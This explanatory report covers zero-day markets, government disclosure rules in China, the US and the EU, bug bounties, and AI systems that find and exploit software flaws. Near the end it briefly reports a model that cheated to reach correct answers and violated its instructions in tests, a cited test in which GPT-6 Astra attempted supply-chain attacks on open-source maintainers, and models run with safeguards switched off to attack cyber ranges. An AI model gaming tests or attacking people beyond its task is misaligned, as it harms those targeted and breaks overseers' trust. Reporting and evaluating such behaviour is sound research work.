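| Pwn2Own | The Zero Day Initiative, Trend Micro's engineers and the vendor | MIIT, if the vendor follows the Chinese rule |
| Vulbox or Bu Tian | The platform and CNCERT/CC, which runs the CNVD | The CNVD's partners, including an MSS office |
| A Chinese vendor | The vendor | MIIT within two days, then the police and CNCERT/CC |

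The table shows only routes written into rules or documented by researchers. A Western intelligence service could also ask a vendor for help or steal its reports, and Microsoft has given outside security companies early warnings. Still, a researcher who uses HackerOne can avoid Chinese reporting duties by picking a vendor that does no business in China, while a researcher who uses Vulbox doesn't have that option for keeping a flaw from the CNVD.

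### Where bounties fall short

The two Pwn2Own events in May and October 2026 brought vendors 145 zero-days for about $2.6 million, which is cheap compared with the cost of large security teams. But bounties and contests pay for reports, which protect users only if vendors write good patches.

Vendors do not always fix the flaws reported to them. TechTarget describes "placebo" patches that leave the underlying flaw open. The Zero Day Initiative responded by giving vendors only 30, 60 or 90 days to correct a faulty patch, depending on the flaw's severity. It also says vendors increasingly neglect the flaws it reports. Trend Micro, which runs the initiative, has a commercial interest in that complaint because it sells protection for unpatched products, but it also handles enough reports to notice a change.

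Researchers also complain about payouts. The Zero Day Initiative pays only the first person to report a flaw in a form it can verify, so someone who reports the same flaw later gets nothing for what may be months of work. At Pwn2Own, the Xint team broke into the Pixel 10 but received $150,000, half the listed prize, because one of its flaws was a collision, meaning it was already known. Interrupt Labs earned $5,000 for taking over a Lexmark printer with a listed prize of $20,000.

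Duplicate reports are useful to the vendor because they show that a flaw is easy enough for others to find. But a researcher who expects a report to be a duplicate has a reason to sell the flaw to a buyer who won't check with the vendor first.

Many bounty terms also forbid researchers to publish without the vendor's permission, and some private programmes forbid participants even to mention that the programme exists. Secrecy makes sense until there is a patch, but after that it mainly protects the vendor's reputation and makes it hard for outsiders to judge complaints about slow patches or low payment.

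The newest problem is the number of poor reports people produce with AI. In August 2026 Apple limited how many reports a researcher can have open at once, after unchecked AI findings filled its queue (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*). Apple also introduced a 30-day suspension period for submissions, according to *Apple a plafonné le nombre de rapports de bogues* (Developpez.com). The open-source project curl, which makes a widely used data-transfer tool, ended its bounty in January 2026.

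Worthless reports take up a vendor's time even if it pays nothing for them, because a wrong report can look convincing and an engineer may need hours to establish that the flaw doesn't exist. Limiting how many reports a researcher can have open at once reduces this work, but it also slows down good researchers who have found many real flaws, perhaps with the help of the same AI systems. While they wait, the flaws stay unpatched and a broker may still be willing to buy them.

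Pwn2Own has much less trouble with false reports because the exploit has to work in front of the organisers. Vendors could apply the same test by accepting only reports with a working demonstration, but they would then collect working exploits, which are much more useful than vague descriptions to a thief or to any ministry that receives copies. The rule would also exclude people who can find a flaw but not exploit it.

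### The President's Cup

Some government contests outside China do not, as far as is known, collect flaws in real products. CISA, the American civilian cyber defence agency, runs one such contest, the President's Cup, for federal employees and the military. Registration for the next edition opened on 1 December 2026, and the finals are in April 2027.

The President's Cup resembles a CTF. Entrants work on challenges prepared by CISA, on a virtual network almost entirely cut off from the internet, and may not bring classified tools. The competition has separate individual tracks for attack and defence, as well as a team contest. Entrants may use AI tools to help with research and code, but must carry out every action on the platform themselves. CISA has published the challenges from earlier editions with guides to solving them, so the government would gain little by keeping the techniques secret.

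The contest can't recruit many people from outside government because only federal civilian staff, serving and reserve military personnel and service academy cadets may enter, not contractors. It can help agencies notice talented people they already employ, and a good result might help someone move from an office job to a specialist unit. Because the contest also tests offensive skills, that could be a unit that attacks foreign networks.

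Unlike the rules of China's Ironman Triathlon, CISA's rules don't offer winners a job or place anyone in a talent database. CISA also tells entrants to compete under names that hide their identity and employer, which makes the public rankings less useful to a foreign service looking for American hackers. People who have finished in the top three in three different years, with at least one win, can no longer win individual awards. CISA says this limit is meant to give new talent more recognition.

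## How Western governments buy, keep and disclose flaws

American agencies find some zero-days themselves and increasingly buy others from private companies, so they don't need contests to collect them. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), a study for the Atlantic Council, is a rare public account of this trade, based on about 30 interviews with sellers, officials and researchers. Many spoke anonymously, and some are the author's industry colleagues, so the prices are insiders' estimates rather than sales records.

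### From a researcher to an agency

A researcher who doesn't know the market may sell a good flaw for $100,000, a former White House cyber official told DeSombre Bernsen, and the government customer may end up paying $750,000 to $1 million for it. The person who did the research then gets 10 to 13 percent of the final price. A sale can go like this:

1. The researcher spends six to eighteen months finding a flaw in a widely used product and building a reliable exploit.
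2. Without contacts in government, the researcher sells to a broker, who may sell to another broker.
3. A specialist company combines the exploit with others into a chain.
4. A large defence contractor delivers the chain under a contract it already holds.
5. The agency, or a company it hires, tests how often the exploit fails.

If the vendor patches the flaw along the way, the exploit loses much of its value. Large contractors can survive that loss, but a small company may go bankrupt over one faulty exploit. Large contractors can also afford the audits and security clearances that government work requires. Foreigners generally can't hold American clearances, but their work reaches the agencies through extra layers of subcontractors, which raises the price.

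These layers also hide where an exploit came from. The agency may not know who found the flaw, and the researcher may not know whether a broker has sold it to a second government. DeSombre Bernsen concludes that governments can almost never be sure that they alone have an exploit they bought.

The agencies' secrecy makes the market less efficient. Some won't tell companies which products they want to break into, so companies spend months on exploits that nobody buys. Others have bought a company's whole catalogue to hide which item they wanted, although rising prices make this less common. Agencies also dislike it when a supplier sells the same exploit to another part of the government, and they rarely buy jointly, so the government may sometimes pay twice.

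### How the Chinese supply differs

DeSombre Bernsen describes China's system as faster, cheaper and less careful than the American one. Provincial and city police offices sign their own contracts with hacking companies. The state keeps prices low and doesn't much mind if investigators identify its hackers. American agencies want exploits that leave no trace, and they are slower to use publicly known flaws.

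This affects how long an exploit remains useful. According to DeSombre Bernsen, elite Chinese teams get a zero-day first, and weaker teams get it once somebody has discovered the attacks. In January 2021, a Chinese group was exploiting a flaw in Microsoft Exchange two days before a Taiwanese researcher reported it. Several other Chinese groups were using it before Microsoft released a patch on 2 March, and mass attacks began the next day. Official sharing would explain this sequence, but so would a leak from Microsoft's early-warning programme, a possibility the company investigated that year.

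The US Cyber Open, the main American contest with government support, involves about 2,000 people, while China's ten largest contests average more than 11,000 each. The NSA recognises 461 university cybersecurity centres, but only 21 of them are certified to teach cyber operations. These training figures are a poor guide to the supply of zero-days, though. DeSombre Bernsen's sources think that only a few hundred people worldwide produce zero-day exploits consistently, so a country could train many people and still depend on a few dozen experts.

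Several American companies told DeSombre Bernsen that they also employ researchers from Europe and South America. China relies mostly on its own people but has started to look abroad. In 2021 the United States blacklisted COSEINC, a Singapore exploit company, probably for selling to the Chinese government.

The largest difference between China and the West may be how their technology companies behave. Apple and Google spend heavily on making exploits harder to build, and Google's researchers once exposed flaws that a Western government was using against terrorists. Chinese technology companies often supply the state instead. DeSombre Bernsen overstates the evidence for some of the Chinese routes, including the one from the MSS's database to its hackers, but the contrast between the companies doesn't depend on that route.

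DeSombre Bernsen wants the United States to set up its own broker to buy flaws directly from small firms and friendly foreigners. That could cut out some middlemen. It would also make the government a more visible buyer of flaws in American products that its own civilian agencies are trying to get patched.

### Who decides whether to tell the vendor

An agency that has a zero-day can use it or get it fixed, but it can't do both for long. The US government chooses through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). "Equities" is officials' word for different agencies' interests in a decision. The Obama administration set up the process, and the Trump administration published its charter in November 2017. Demands for openness had grown after a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked NSA hacking tools, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security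 Vulnerabilities* (2017).

Ten departments and agencies sit on the review board under the charter:

- the Defense Department, including the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking command;
- the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence;
- the Justice Department, including the FBI;
- the departments of Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy;
- the White House budget office.

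White House staff chair the board, and the NSA does its administrative work. Agencies submit flaws that are new to them and not publicly known. The other members are told within one working day and then have five working days to object to the submitting agency's recommendation. If they disagree, they have another seven working days to negotiate before the board votes. If the board decides to disclose a flaw, it aims to tell the vendor within seven working days. The board reviews withheld flaws every year.

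On the defensive side, the board considers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attack could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence, military operations and police work, and asks whether the agency could get the same result another way. It also considers what would happen to American companies and foreign relations if the public learned that the government had known about the flaw.

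The charter exempts sensitive operations and flaws covered by an agreement with a foreign government or private company. Each agency records its own exemptions and reports them to the board's chair. DeSombre Bernsen says that every flaw sold to the government goes through the process unless an agency gets a waiver for an urgent national security need. The charter's wording seems looser, because a seller could make secrecy a condition of the sale. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside company to open a terrorist's iPhone, then said it couldn't submit the flaw for review because it hadn't bought the technical details.

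The process is also easy to change. Critics welcomed the charter's list of members, but one critic, Andi Wilson of the think tank New America, pointed out that the process is policy, not law, and that any administration could alter it "with the stroke of a pen" (FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017)). That May, senators had introduced a bill to put the process into law. Congress has since required annual figures, but the president still controls the board's rules.

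Senator Ron Wyden published the first of those figures at the end of the Biden administration. In fiscal year 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws to vendors or the public, according to ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Twenty-nine were new submissions and ten were reconsidered from earlier years, so users of those ten products had probably been exposed to a flaw their government knew about for a year or more. Nobody knows how many of the 39 vendors have patched, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

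The public still does not know how many flaws the board kept. Zetter explains in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that a classified version of the report must tell Congress how many flaws agencies submitted and how many they excluded from review. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91 percent of the flaws that went through its own review. If that rate had applied across the government in 2023, the 29 new disclosures would imply about 32 new cases, with only three flaws kept. That seems very few for a government that has an industry building exploits for it. Either the disclosure rate has fallen or many of the flaws the government pays for never reach the board.

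### How kept flaws escape

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for the part of Windows that shares files over a network. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years before warning Microsoft. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March that year, and the Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later.

On 12 May somebody released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers, encrypting files and demanding a ransom. It hit more than 200,000 machines in some 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. The United States later blamed North Korea. On 27 June Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine with NotPetya, and the damage spread to companies around the world. NotPetya used stolen passwords as well as EternalBlue, so it could infect patched computers.

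The two attacks came 59 and 105 days after the patch, so the NSA's warning helped, but it came too late for users who were slow to update. If Microsoft had learned of the flaw five years earlier, far fewer machines would have been vulnerable in 2017, but the NSA would have lost five years of intelligence. *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (a 2024 law journal article) uses the two attacks to illustrate the risks of government hacking and argues that those risks are greatest when the government buys its tools.

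An opponent can also learn of a flaw without a leak. DeSombre Bernsen notes that Chinese hackers exploited a flaw linked to the NSA's tools before the Shadow Brokers published them. Either a Chinese team had found the same flaw, or it had caught the NSA using the exploit and rebuilt it from what it saw. The second explanation would mean that a state can give its opponents an exploit by using it against them.

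The case of Peter Williams shows the danger from insiders most clearly. He ran Trenchant, a division of the contractor L3Harris that builds hacking tools for the United States and its closest intelligence allies. He had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency and then for one of the two companies that became Trenchant (Uren, 2025, *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*).

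Williams admitted taking at least eight exploits or parts of exploits, according to CyberScoop. The buyer appears to have been Operation Zero, a Russian broker that says it resells to customers outside NATO, including the Russian government. Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days* reports a price of up to $4 million in cryptocurrency. A court sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison and ordered the forfeiture of $1.3 million, a house and luxury goods.

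Trenchant estimated its loss at $35 million, according to ClearanceJobs' *U.S. Defense Contractor Faces 87 Months in Prison for Selling Secrets* (2026). If there were only eight items, the estimate works out to about $4.4 million each, whereas the broker had offered at most $500,000 each. The company's figure probably includes expected sales to several governments. The US Treasury sanctioned the broker in February 2026.

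It's still unclear which tools Williams sold. Zetter reports in *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* that the defence claimed Williams had access to all of Trenchant's products and chose the ones "least likely to create harm". Nobody outside the case can check that claim, and people who use the affected products can't tell whether they were at risk.

The VEP offers little protection against this kind of theft. It covers only flaws that agencies hold, so a contractor can stockpile its own without any official weighing the danger to the public. Once an agency learns of a theft, it has a strong reason to warn the vendors, but there is no public record of whether any agency did so here.

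### The odds that a secret stays secret

The case for keeping a flaw depends heavily on how likely somebody else is to find it. If the chance of that happening in any given year is a constant r, the chance that nobody else finds it for t years is (1 − r)^t.

The two best-known estimates of r date from 2017. Ablon and Bogart, using RAND's collection of real exploits, found that outsiders had discovered and published about 5.7 percent of a stock of flaws after a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris looked for duplicate reports among more than 4,300 flaws in products such as Chrome, Firefox and Android, and estimated r at 15 to 20 percent. The table shows the chance that a flaw is still secret.

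| Yearly rediscovery rate | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (Ablon and Bogart) | 94% | 89% | 75% |
| 15% (Herr, Schneier and Morris, low) | 85% | 72% | 44% |
| 20% (Herr, Schneier and Morris, high) | 80% | 64% | 33% |

The RAND estimate implies that someone else will have found a flaw within two years in 11 percent of cases, and the other estimate implies 28 to 36 percent. Over five years, as long as the NSA reportedly used EternalBlue, the chance is between one in four and two in three.

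Part of the gap comes from differences in the flaws studied. Herr, Schneier and Morris studied flaws that people had reported to vendors, many of which were probably easy to find. RAND studied flaws from a skilled private team that looked for ones worth keeping. An intelligence agency's stock should resemble RAND's sample more closely.

But RAND's rate is probably too low, because it counts only discoveries that became public, and a foreign intelligence service that finds the same flaw won't announce it. The 6.9-year average life of RAND's flaws also implies a yearly loss of 13 or 14 percent, which is much higher than RAND's rate. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because the loss includes flaws that their owners disclosed.

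An agency that keeps many flaws faces worse odds than the table suggests. If it keeps ten, the chance that others find at least one of them within a year is 44 percent at RAND's rate and 80 to 89 percent at the higher ones. The formula also leaves out leaks, which can expose several flaws at once. The Shadow Brokers and Williams each obtained several tools this way.

Supporters of keeping flaws argue that when r is low, an agency that tells the vendor loses a good source of intelligence and takes little away from its adversaries, who mostly hold different flaws. They add that a high r isn't as bad as it looks, because the other finder may be a researcher who reports the flaw, which gets it patched. Critics reply that keeping the flaw secret benefits one agency but puts everybody who uses the product at risk without their knowledge.

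How long an agency keeps a flaw matters as much as the rate at which others rediscover it. An agency that uses a flaw for a six-month operation and then reports it runs only a 3 to 11 percent risk that somebody else will find it first, which is a good argument for short deadlines. The VEP's yearly review is better than none, but ten of the 39 flaws disclosed in 2023 had been through the process before, so the board does keep some flaws beyond their first review.

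DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees say independent discoveries of the same flaw are becoming more common, though the study gives no rate. Both estimates of r also predate AI systems that find flaws, so the true rate is probably higher now.

### Europe's 24-hour rule

The European Union now has a compulsory reporting rule with a shorter deadline than China's. Its Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU, and the reporting duty took effect on 11 September 2026, more than a year before the law's other product rules (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has launched the platform for these reports (Markovic 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*).

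The main difference from China's rule is what triggers the duty. An EU vendor has to report a flaw only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious attacker has exploited it without the system owner's permission. It must also report severe security incidents. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the vendor reports a flaw in three stages:

| Deadline | What the vendor must provide |
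|---|---|
| 24 hours after learning of the attacks | Its name, the product and a title for the report |
| 72 hours after learning of them | The general nature of the flaw and the exploit, and what the vendor and users can do about it |
| 14 days after a patch or other fix is available | A full description, including severity and impact |

Each report goes to ENISA and to a computer security incident response team (CSIRT) in the country where the vendor has its main establishment. That team forwards it to the CSIRTs in the other countries where the product is sold. Organisations that support open-source software have the same reporting duty, to the extent that they help develop the product, according to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026).

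In October 2023, while the law was still a draft, more than 50 security experts objected in an open letter. They argued that dozens of government agencies would gain access to a running list of unpatched flaws, and that the list would attract thieves and tempt intelligence services to use it. They asked the EU to forbid agencies from using the reports for surveillance or attack, and to require reports only after a fix was available.

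Legislators kept the 24-hour deadline. Reporting in stages answers part of the objection, because the vendor doesn't have to give a full technical description until users can protect themselves. MIIT's form, by contrast, is due within two days and includes exact instructions for triggering the flaw. But someone who steals even a short warning that attackers are exploiting a particular firewall learns where to look for the flaw.

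The platform's store of unpatched flaws should also stay small. Even if all 90 zero-days in Google's count for 2025 had been in products sold in Europe and each had taken 30 days to patch, the platform would have held about seven at a time. At least one attacker already knew about each flaw, so a leak would let more attackers use it. The platform is also due to accept voluntary reports of flaws that nobody has exploited yet, which could make it a better target.

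The CSIRT that first receives a report can delay sending it to other countries if spreading it would create a greater security risk. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page records that the Commission adopted detailed conditions for such delays in December 2025. In exceptional cases, the vendor can ask that ENISA receive only part of the 72-hour report. ENISA must secure and test the reporting platform, and tell the Commission and the national CSIRTs if anyone breaches it.

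Delay keeps defenders in the other countries from hearing about an attack that may reach them next. It also leaves the details with the team that first received them, which matters if that team has ties to spies. Spain's CCN-CERT, for example, is part of the country's intelligence service. Whether such a team sees the reports depends on which team each country designates and what that team passes on. ENISA's description of the safeguards does not include the ban on offensive use that the experts wanted.

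### China, the United States and the EU compared

The United States has no general rule requiring companies to report flaws to the government, but some do so voluntarily. Bloomberg reported in 2013 that Microsoft told American intelligence agencies about flaws before releasing patches. Microsoft said this gave the government an early start on protecting itself, and China defends its reporting rule in much the same way. Unlike Chinese vendors, American companies can legally refuse to share this information.

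The American column below describes the VEP, which covers flaws that the government itself has found or bought.

| | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Vendors | Government agencies | Vendors and some open-source organisations |
| What | Flaws in their products | Newly found or bought flaws, with exceptions | Flaws that attackers are exploiting |
| When | Within two days | No fixed deadline | Within 24 hours, then 72 hours, then after a fix |
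| To whom | MIIT | The VEP board, through the NSA | A national CSIRT and ENISA |
| Who else sees it | The police and CNCERT/CC, possibly its partners | The vendor, if the board decides to disclose | CSIRTs in other EU countries, and market regulators if needed |
| Does an offensive agency have access? | Yes, the police; probably the MSS | Yes, the NSA, CIA and Cyber Command | Not by design, but some national teams may have ties to one |

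## AI systems that find flaws, and what state contests contribute to them

Few people can find and exploit a zero-day in a phone or a mail server, and a handful of them have produced much of China's known output. A program that did the same work would ease the shortage. For a decade, governments have used contests to develop such programs, starting with the Cyber Grand Challenge, which DARPA, the American military's research agency, held in Las Vegas in August 2016.

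### Machines against machines

More than 100 teams registered for the challenge, and 28 took part in a qualifying round in 2015. Their systems had 24 hours to search 131 programs, and together they found flaws in 99. DARPA gave each of the seven finalists $750,000 to prepare.

In the final, each team's machine defended its own copies of a set of programs and attacked the other teams' copies. Nobody could help it for 11 hours. The machine had to:

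1. find a flaw in a program it had never seen;
2. write an attack that proved the flaw was real;
3. patch its own copy without breaking the program or slowing it down;
4. decide which of these jobs deserved its limited computing power.

The machine with the highest attack score combined two older techniques, fuzzing and symbolic execution. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. Symbolic execution works out which inputs would reach parts of the code that fuzzing has not. The contest programs were much simpler than commercial software and ran on a stripped-down operating system.

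Mayhem, a system from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize. It then entered the human CTF at DEF CON and lost to all 14 teams, although it was briefly ahead of two of them. According to *Robot Hacking Games* (Cary, 2021), DARPA planned no second challenge and split the research on automatic exploits and automatic patches between separate programmes.

### The Robot Hacking Games

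Chinese officials had followed the American contest since DARPA announced it. Xu Guibao, a senior manager at a think tank under MIIT, called Mayhem's brief lead over human teams the "AlphaGo incident in the field of cybersecurity", after the program that beat a champion at the board game Go. The head of Qihoo 360 called automated flaw-finding tools an "Assassin's Mace", a Chinese term for a weapon that gives the weaker side an advantage.

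China held its first International Robot Hacking Game in Wuhan in late 2017. It tested the same skills as DARPA's contest, and teams decorated their server racks with similar lights and coloured trim. Three of the 22 teams came from abroad, including one of DARPA's finalists. One Chinese team, which didn't win, reportedly just entered code that a participant in the American contest had published. The National University of Defense Technology, a PLA academy, won.

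The MSS's 13th Bureau and the Ministry of Education managed the first three of these contests. Cary thinks the bureau's motive is unclear because it secures government agencies but some of its regional offices also take part in hacking operations. The education ministry's involvement is consistent with ordinary training.

The PLA began to run contests itself two years after its academy won in Wuhan. Its Information Engineering University, then part of the military's hacking branch, and the CAC oversaw a robot contest at the Qiang Wang Cup. In 2021 a laboratory under the PLA's Equipment Development Department, which oversees weapons development, ran another contest, the Zongheng Cup. It included teams of two people and one automated system, so the PLA could see how well the tools worked with human operators.

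A weapons department has little reason to run a student contest unless it wants the tools or the people who build them. But Cary names no system that went from one of these contests into military use, and nobody had yet built a tool that could reliably find, exploit and patch flaws by itself. Prizes at the state contests were about $50,000, compared with $250,000 at private ones, but Party committees at universities and companies could still encourage teams to enter.

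### The AI Cyber Challenge and China's newer contests

DARPA returned to the subject with its AI Cyber Challenge, which began in 2023 and finished at DEF CON in August 2025. This time the systems used language models as well as fuzzing. They searched 54 million lines of real open-source code in which the organisers had planted 70 flaws. By DARPA's count, the finalists' systems found 54 of the flaws (77 percent) and patched 43 (61 percent). In the semi-final a year earlier, they had found 37 percent and patched 25 percent.

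The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote patches for 11 of them. The average task cost about $152. Team Atlanta, whose members came from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two South Korean universities, won $4 million.

Systems in the new contest did not attack their rivals. A system had to show that a flaw was real, for instance by crashing the program, but it earned nothing for turning the crash into a way to break in. The seven finalists also agreed to publish their systems as open source, and four did so at once. Publication helps volunteers who maintain software, but also any Chinese team or agency that wants to study the best American designs.

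China has published far less about its own recent contests. No results are public from the AI challenge at the 2024 Matrix Cup or the track for AI agents at the 2026 Tianfu Cup. (An agent is a model that can run programs and act on what it sees, step by step.)

A contest in Hong Kong was more open. Qianlong's *首届“人工智能网络安全挑战赛”决赛在中国香港举行* (2026), an article on a Beijing news site, reports that 290 Chinese and foreign teams entered. They solved puzzles online in July, and 40 reached the final on 23 August, where agents they had designed looked for flaws in a simulated attack-and-defence setting. The organisers were the Hong Kong government's digital policy office, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a local professional association and China Mobile's Hong Kong company.

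The 2026 contest's stated purpose was to explore AI for network defence, and its organisers included no police, intelligence or military body. The field was 13 times as large as in Wuhan in 2017, but teams in 2026 could start from a model that somebody else had trained, while those in 2017 had to build almost the whole system themselves.

### 2,436 flaws from one company

The Beijing company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, announced its model GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download and modify it, but the company delayed the download by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Zhipu found 2,436 flaws, some about 40 years old, in 269 projects, including operating systems, browser engines and network protocols.

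For comparison, the 151 companies that supplied the MSS's database in 2023 employed at least 1,190 researchers and together had to send it at least 1,955 flaws a year. Google said in August 2025 that its agent Big Sleep had reported its first 20 flaws. These counts aren't equivalent, because a supplier to the MSS may have to find flaws in closed commercial products, while Zhipu searched open-source code.

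Sources differ on how serious the flaws are. SC Media describes 1,097 of them as medium to high severity. The Italian software company noze, which read Zhipu's public register four days after the launch, classes the same 1,097 as critical or high, as does Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The register then gave details of only 53 flaws, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

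GLM-5.3 did best on CyberGym, a benchmark made from 1,507 flaws that developers of 188 open-source projects have already patched. The model gets the old code and a short description of the flaw, and must write an input that crashes the old version but not the patched one. This is easier than searching a large program without a hint, and turning a crash into an exploit takes more work. When researchers followed up 759 crashes from the benchmark, they confirmed nine zero-days, according to noze.

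| Test | Task | GLM-5.3 | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Trigger a known flaw | 84.5% | 83.8% (Anthropic's Mythos 5) |
| ExploitBench | Turn a real flaw into a working exploit | 54.4% | 78.0% (Anthropic); later 100% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra) |
| ExploitGym | Exploit flaws in ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel | 105 of 869 tasks | 216 (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol), 181 (Anthropic's Fable 5) |

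In these results, GLM-5.3 matched the American models at triggering flaws but was well behind at exploiting them. The CyberGym figures and the first two ExploitBench figures come from Baptista and Chen of Reuters, who compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, though Axios names the Anthropic model as Fable 5. The ExploitGym results come from noze's account, and the perfect score comes from Gooding's post *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

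### The American models

The security company Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on real targets, where it found and exploited several zero-days that its predecessor had missed. They included a memory error in a widely used database system and flaws in mobile devices, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Phones are among the targets for which contests and brokers have paid the most.

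Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) instead uses cyber ranges to test whether a model can get through a whole network without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Two months earlier, the best single attempt by any model had completed 22 of the simulation's 32 steps.

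The institute then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy. It built the range with the security firm SpecterOps, followed many of the practices that defenders recommend and planted no way in. The results come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
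| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen on its ranges before. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, so an ordinary customer would not get these results. A state that trains its own model, or downloads an open one, can remove the safeguards too.

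### How far behind the open models are

China's public models are a few months behind the American leaders in hacking. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026), a study by Epoch AI, places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In July AISI had put the gap for open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. The American government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), found that GLM-5.3's predecessor, released in June, was about equal in cyber ability to an Anthropic model from February.

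The institute warned that its estimate could not predict how soon open models would match the latest gains in ability. Open models may also be better at practical work than the gap suggests. Yam News' *中國開源模型奪駭客競賽冠軍* (2026), a Taiwanese report, describes a team that used only a GLM model for a whole season of bug hunting on HackerOne and finished first.

The winner was almost certainly Tenzai, a company that builds an AI hacker and enters it in contests. The article calls the team Tenable, which is the name of a large American security company, but it gives the chief executive's name as Pavel Gurvich, who is the chief executive and co-founder of Tenzai. Somebody probably confused the two company names in translation.

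XBOW's AI tool topped HackerOne's American leaderboard after reporting 285 flaws, according to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. XBOW used ordinary software, not a language model, to check that each flaw was real.

### What state control could add

China's agencies have exploits from contests, flaw reports from companies and possibly records from the ranges. All of these could help a state build or use AI for attacks, but the evidence differs for each.

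| Possible contribution | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Secret flaws and exploits as training data | Conjecture |
| Range logs as records of expert work | Conjecture, though companies sell similar material |
| Contests as tests of agents | Documented since 2017 |
| Less need for a few elite researchers | Documented for AI generally, but not as a result of state control |

A developer could train a model on secret flaws by showing it the faulty code, the trigger and the finished exploit. Many such examples are already public for open-source software, and researchers used them to build CyberGym. Secret reports would add the most for closed products such as firewalls and phones, whose code and exploits seldom become public.

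Even the largest contests produce only dozens of these examples, or perhaps a hundred. The MSS's database receives reports of far more flaws each year, and its operators ask for proof-of-concept code, so it would be a much larger source of training material.

Nobody has shown that an agency has trained a model this way, but outsiders might not notice if one had. A model can reproduce parts of its training data, so releasing it could reveal the exploits. An agency would therefore keep such a model private, and the scores of public models like GLM-5.3 are weak evidence of whether one exists.

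An agency can also give a secret report to an existing model, without training the model on it. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested a similar approach in *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*. Firefox's developers publish fixes to the browser's code before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 used those fixes to build working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

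A fix shows only which code changed, whereas MIIT asks on its form how to trigger the flaw. An agency with both the reports and the product's code could therefore probably at least match the results of the Firefox test. This is an inference from that test, but it requires fewer assumptions than the idea of secret training.

### Ranges as a training ground

A log from a cyber range could show a model what a good hacker typed, how the system responded and what the hacker tried next. The range itself may be more useful than the log, because a model can attempt the same challenge there thousands of times. The training program can automatically check which attempts captured the flag and make the successful behaviour more likely.

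Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks in controlled environments, and needed more environments than its developers could build. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it had AI agents build them and used other agents to check that the tasks were solvable. China's contests could have supplied some of these environments. Cary and Benincasa counted 554 contest rounds. If each used 20 challenges, the total would be about 11,000, though 20 is a guess and many challenges would be repeats.

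Training on old student challenges may no longer improve a model much. In 2025 GPT-5 finished one of the year's hardest CTFs ahead of 93 percent of human entrants, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview could solve 73 percent of AISI's expert-level challenges. Elite rounds and records of how defenders responded would be more useful, but there are far fewer of them.

Private companies sell similar material, so a Western laboratory can buy some of what a Chinese one might get from a ministry. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) tests models on 100 private web challenges, and the company also offers such challenges as training data. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, solved 22, one more than the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. SpecterOps rents out ranges for testing AI (*Cyber Ranges for AI*).

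### Testing agents and replacing experts

Contests are better established as tests of AI systems. A model cannot have memorised the answer to a new challenge, because none has been published. Attack-and-defence finals are also more realistic than most benchmarks, because opponents fight back. Tenzai chose contests partly to avoid memorised answers, and says its agent outperforms about 99 percent of human competitors.

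Testers also learn how an agent misbehaves. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model carried out multistage attacks in some of Irregular's tests and violated its instructions in others. A military unit would want to discover such violations on a cyber range, before the agent attacked the wrong network or exposed an operation.

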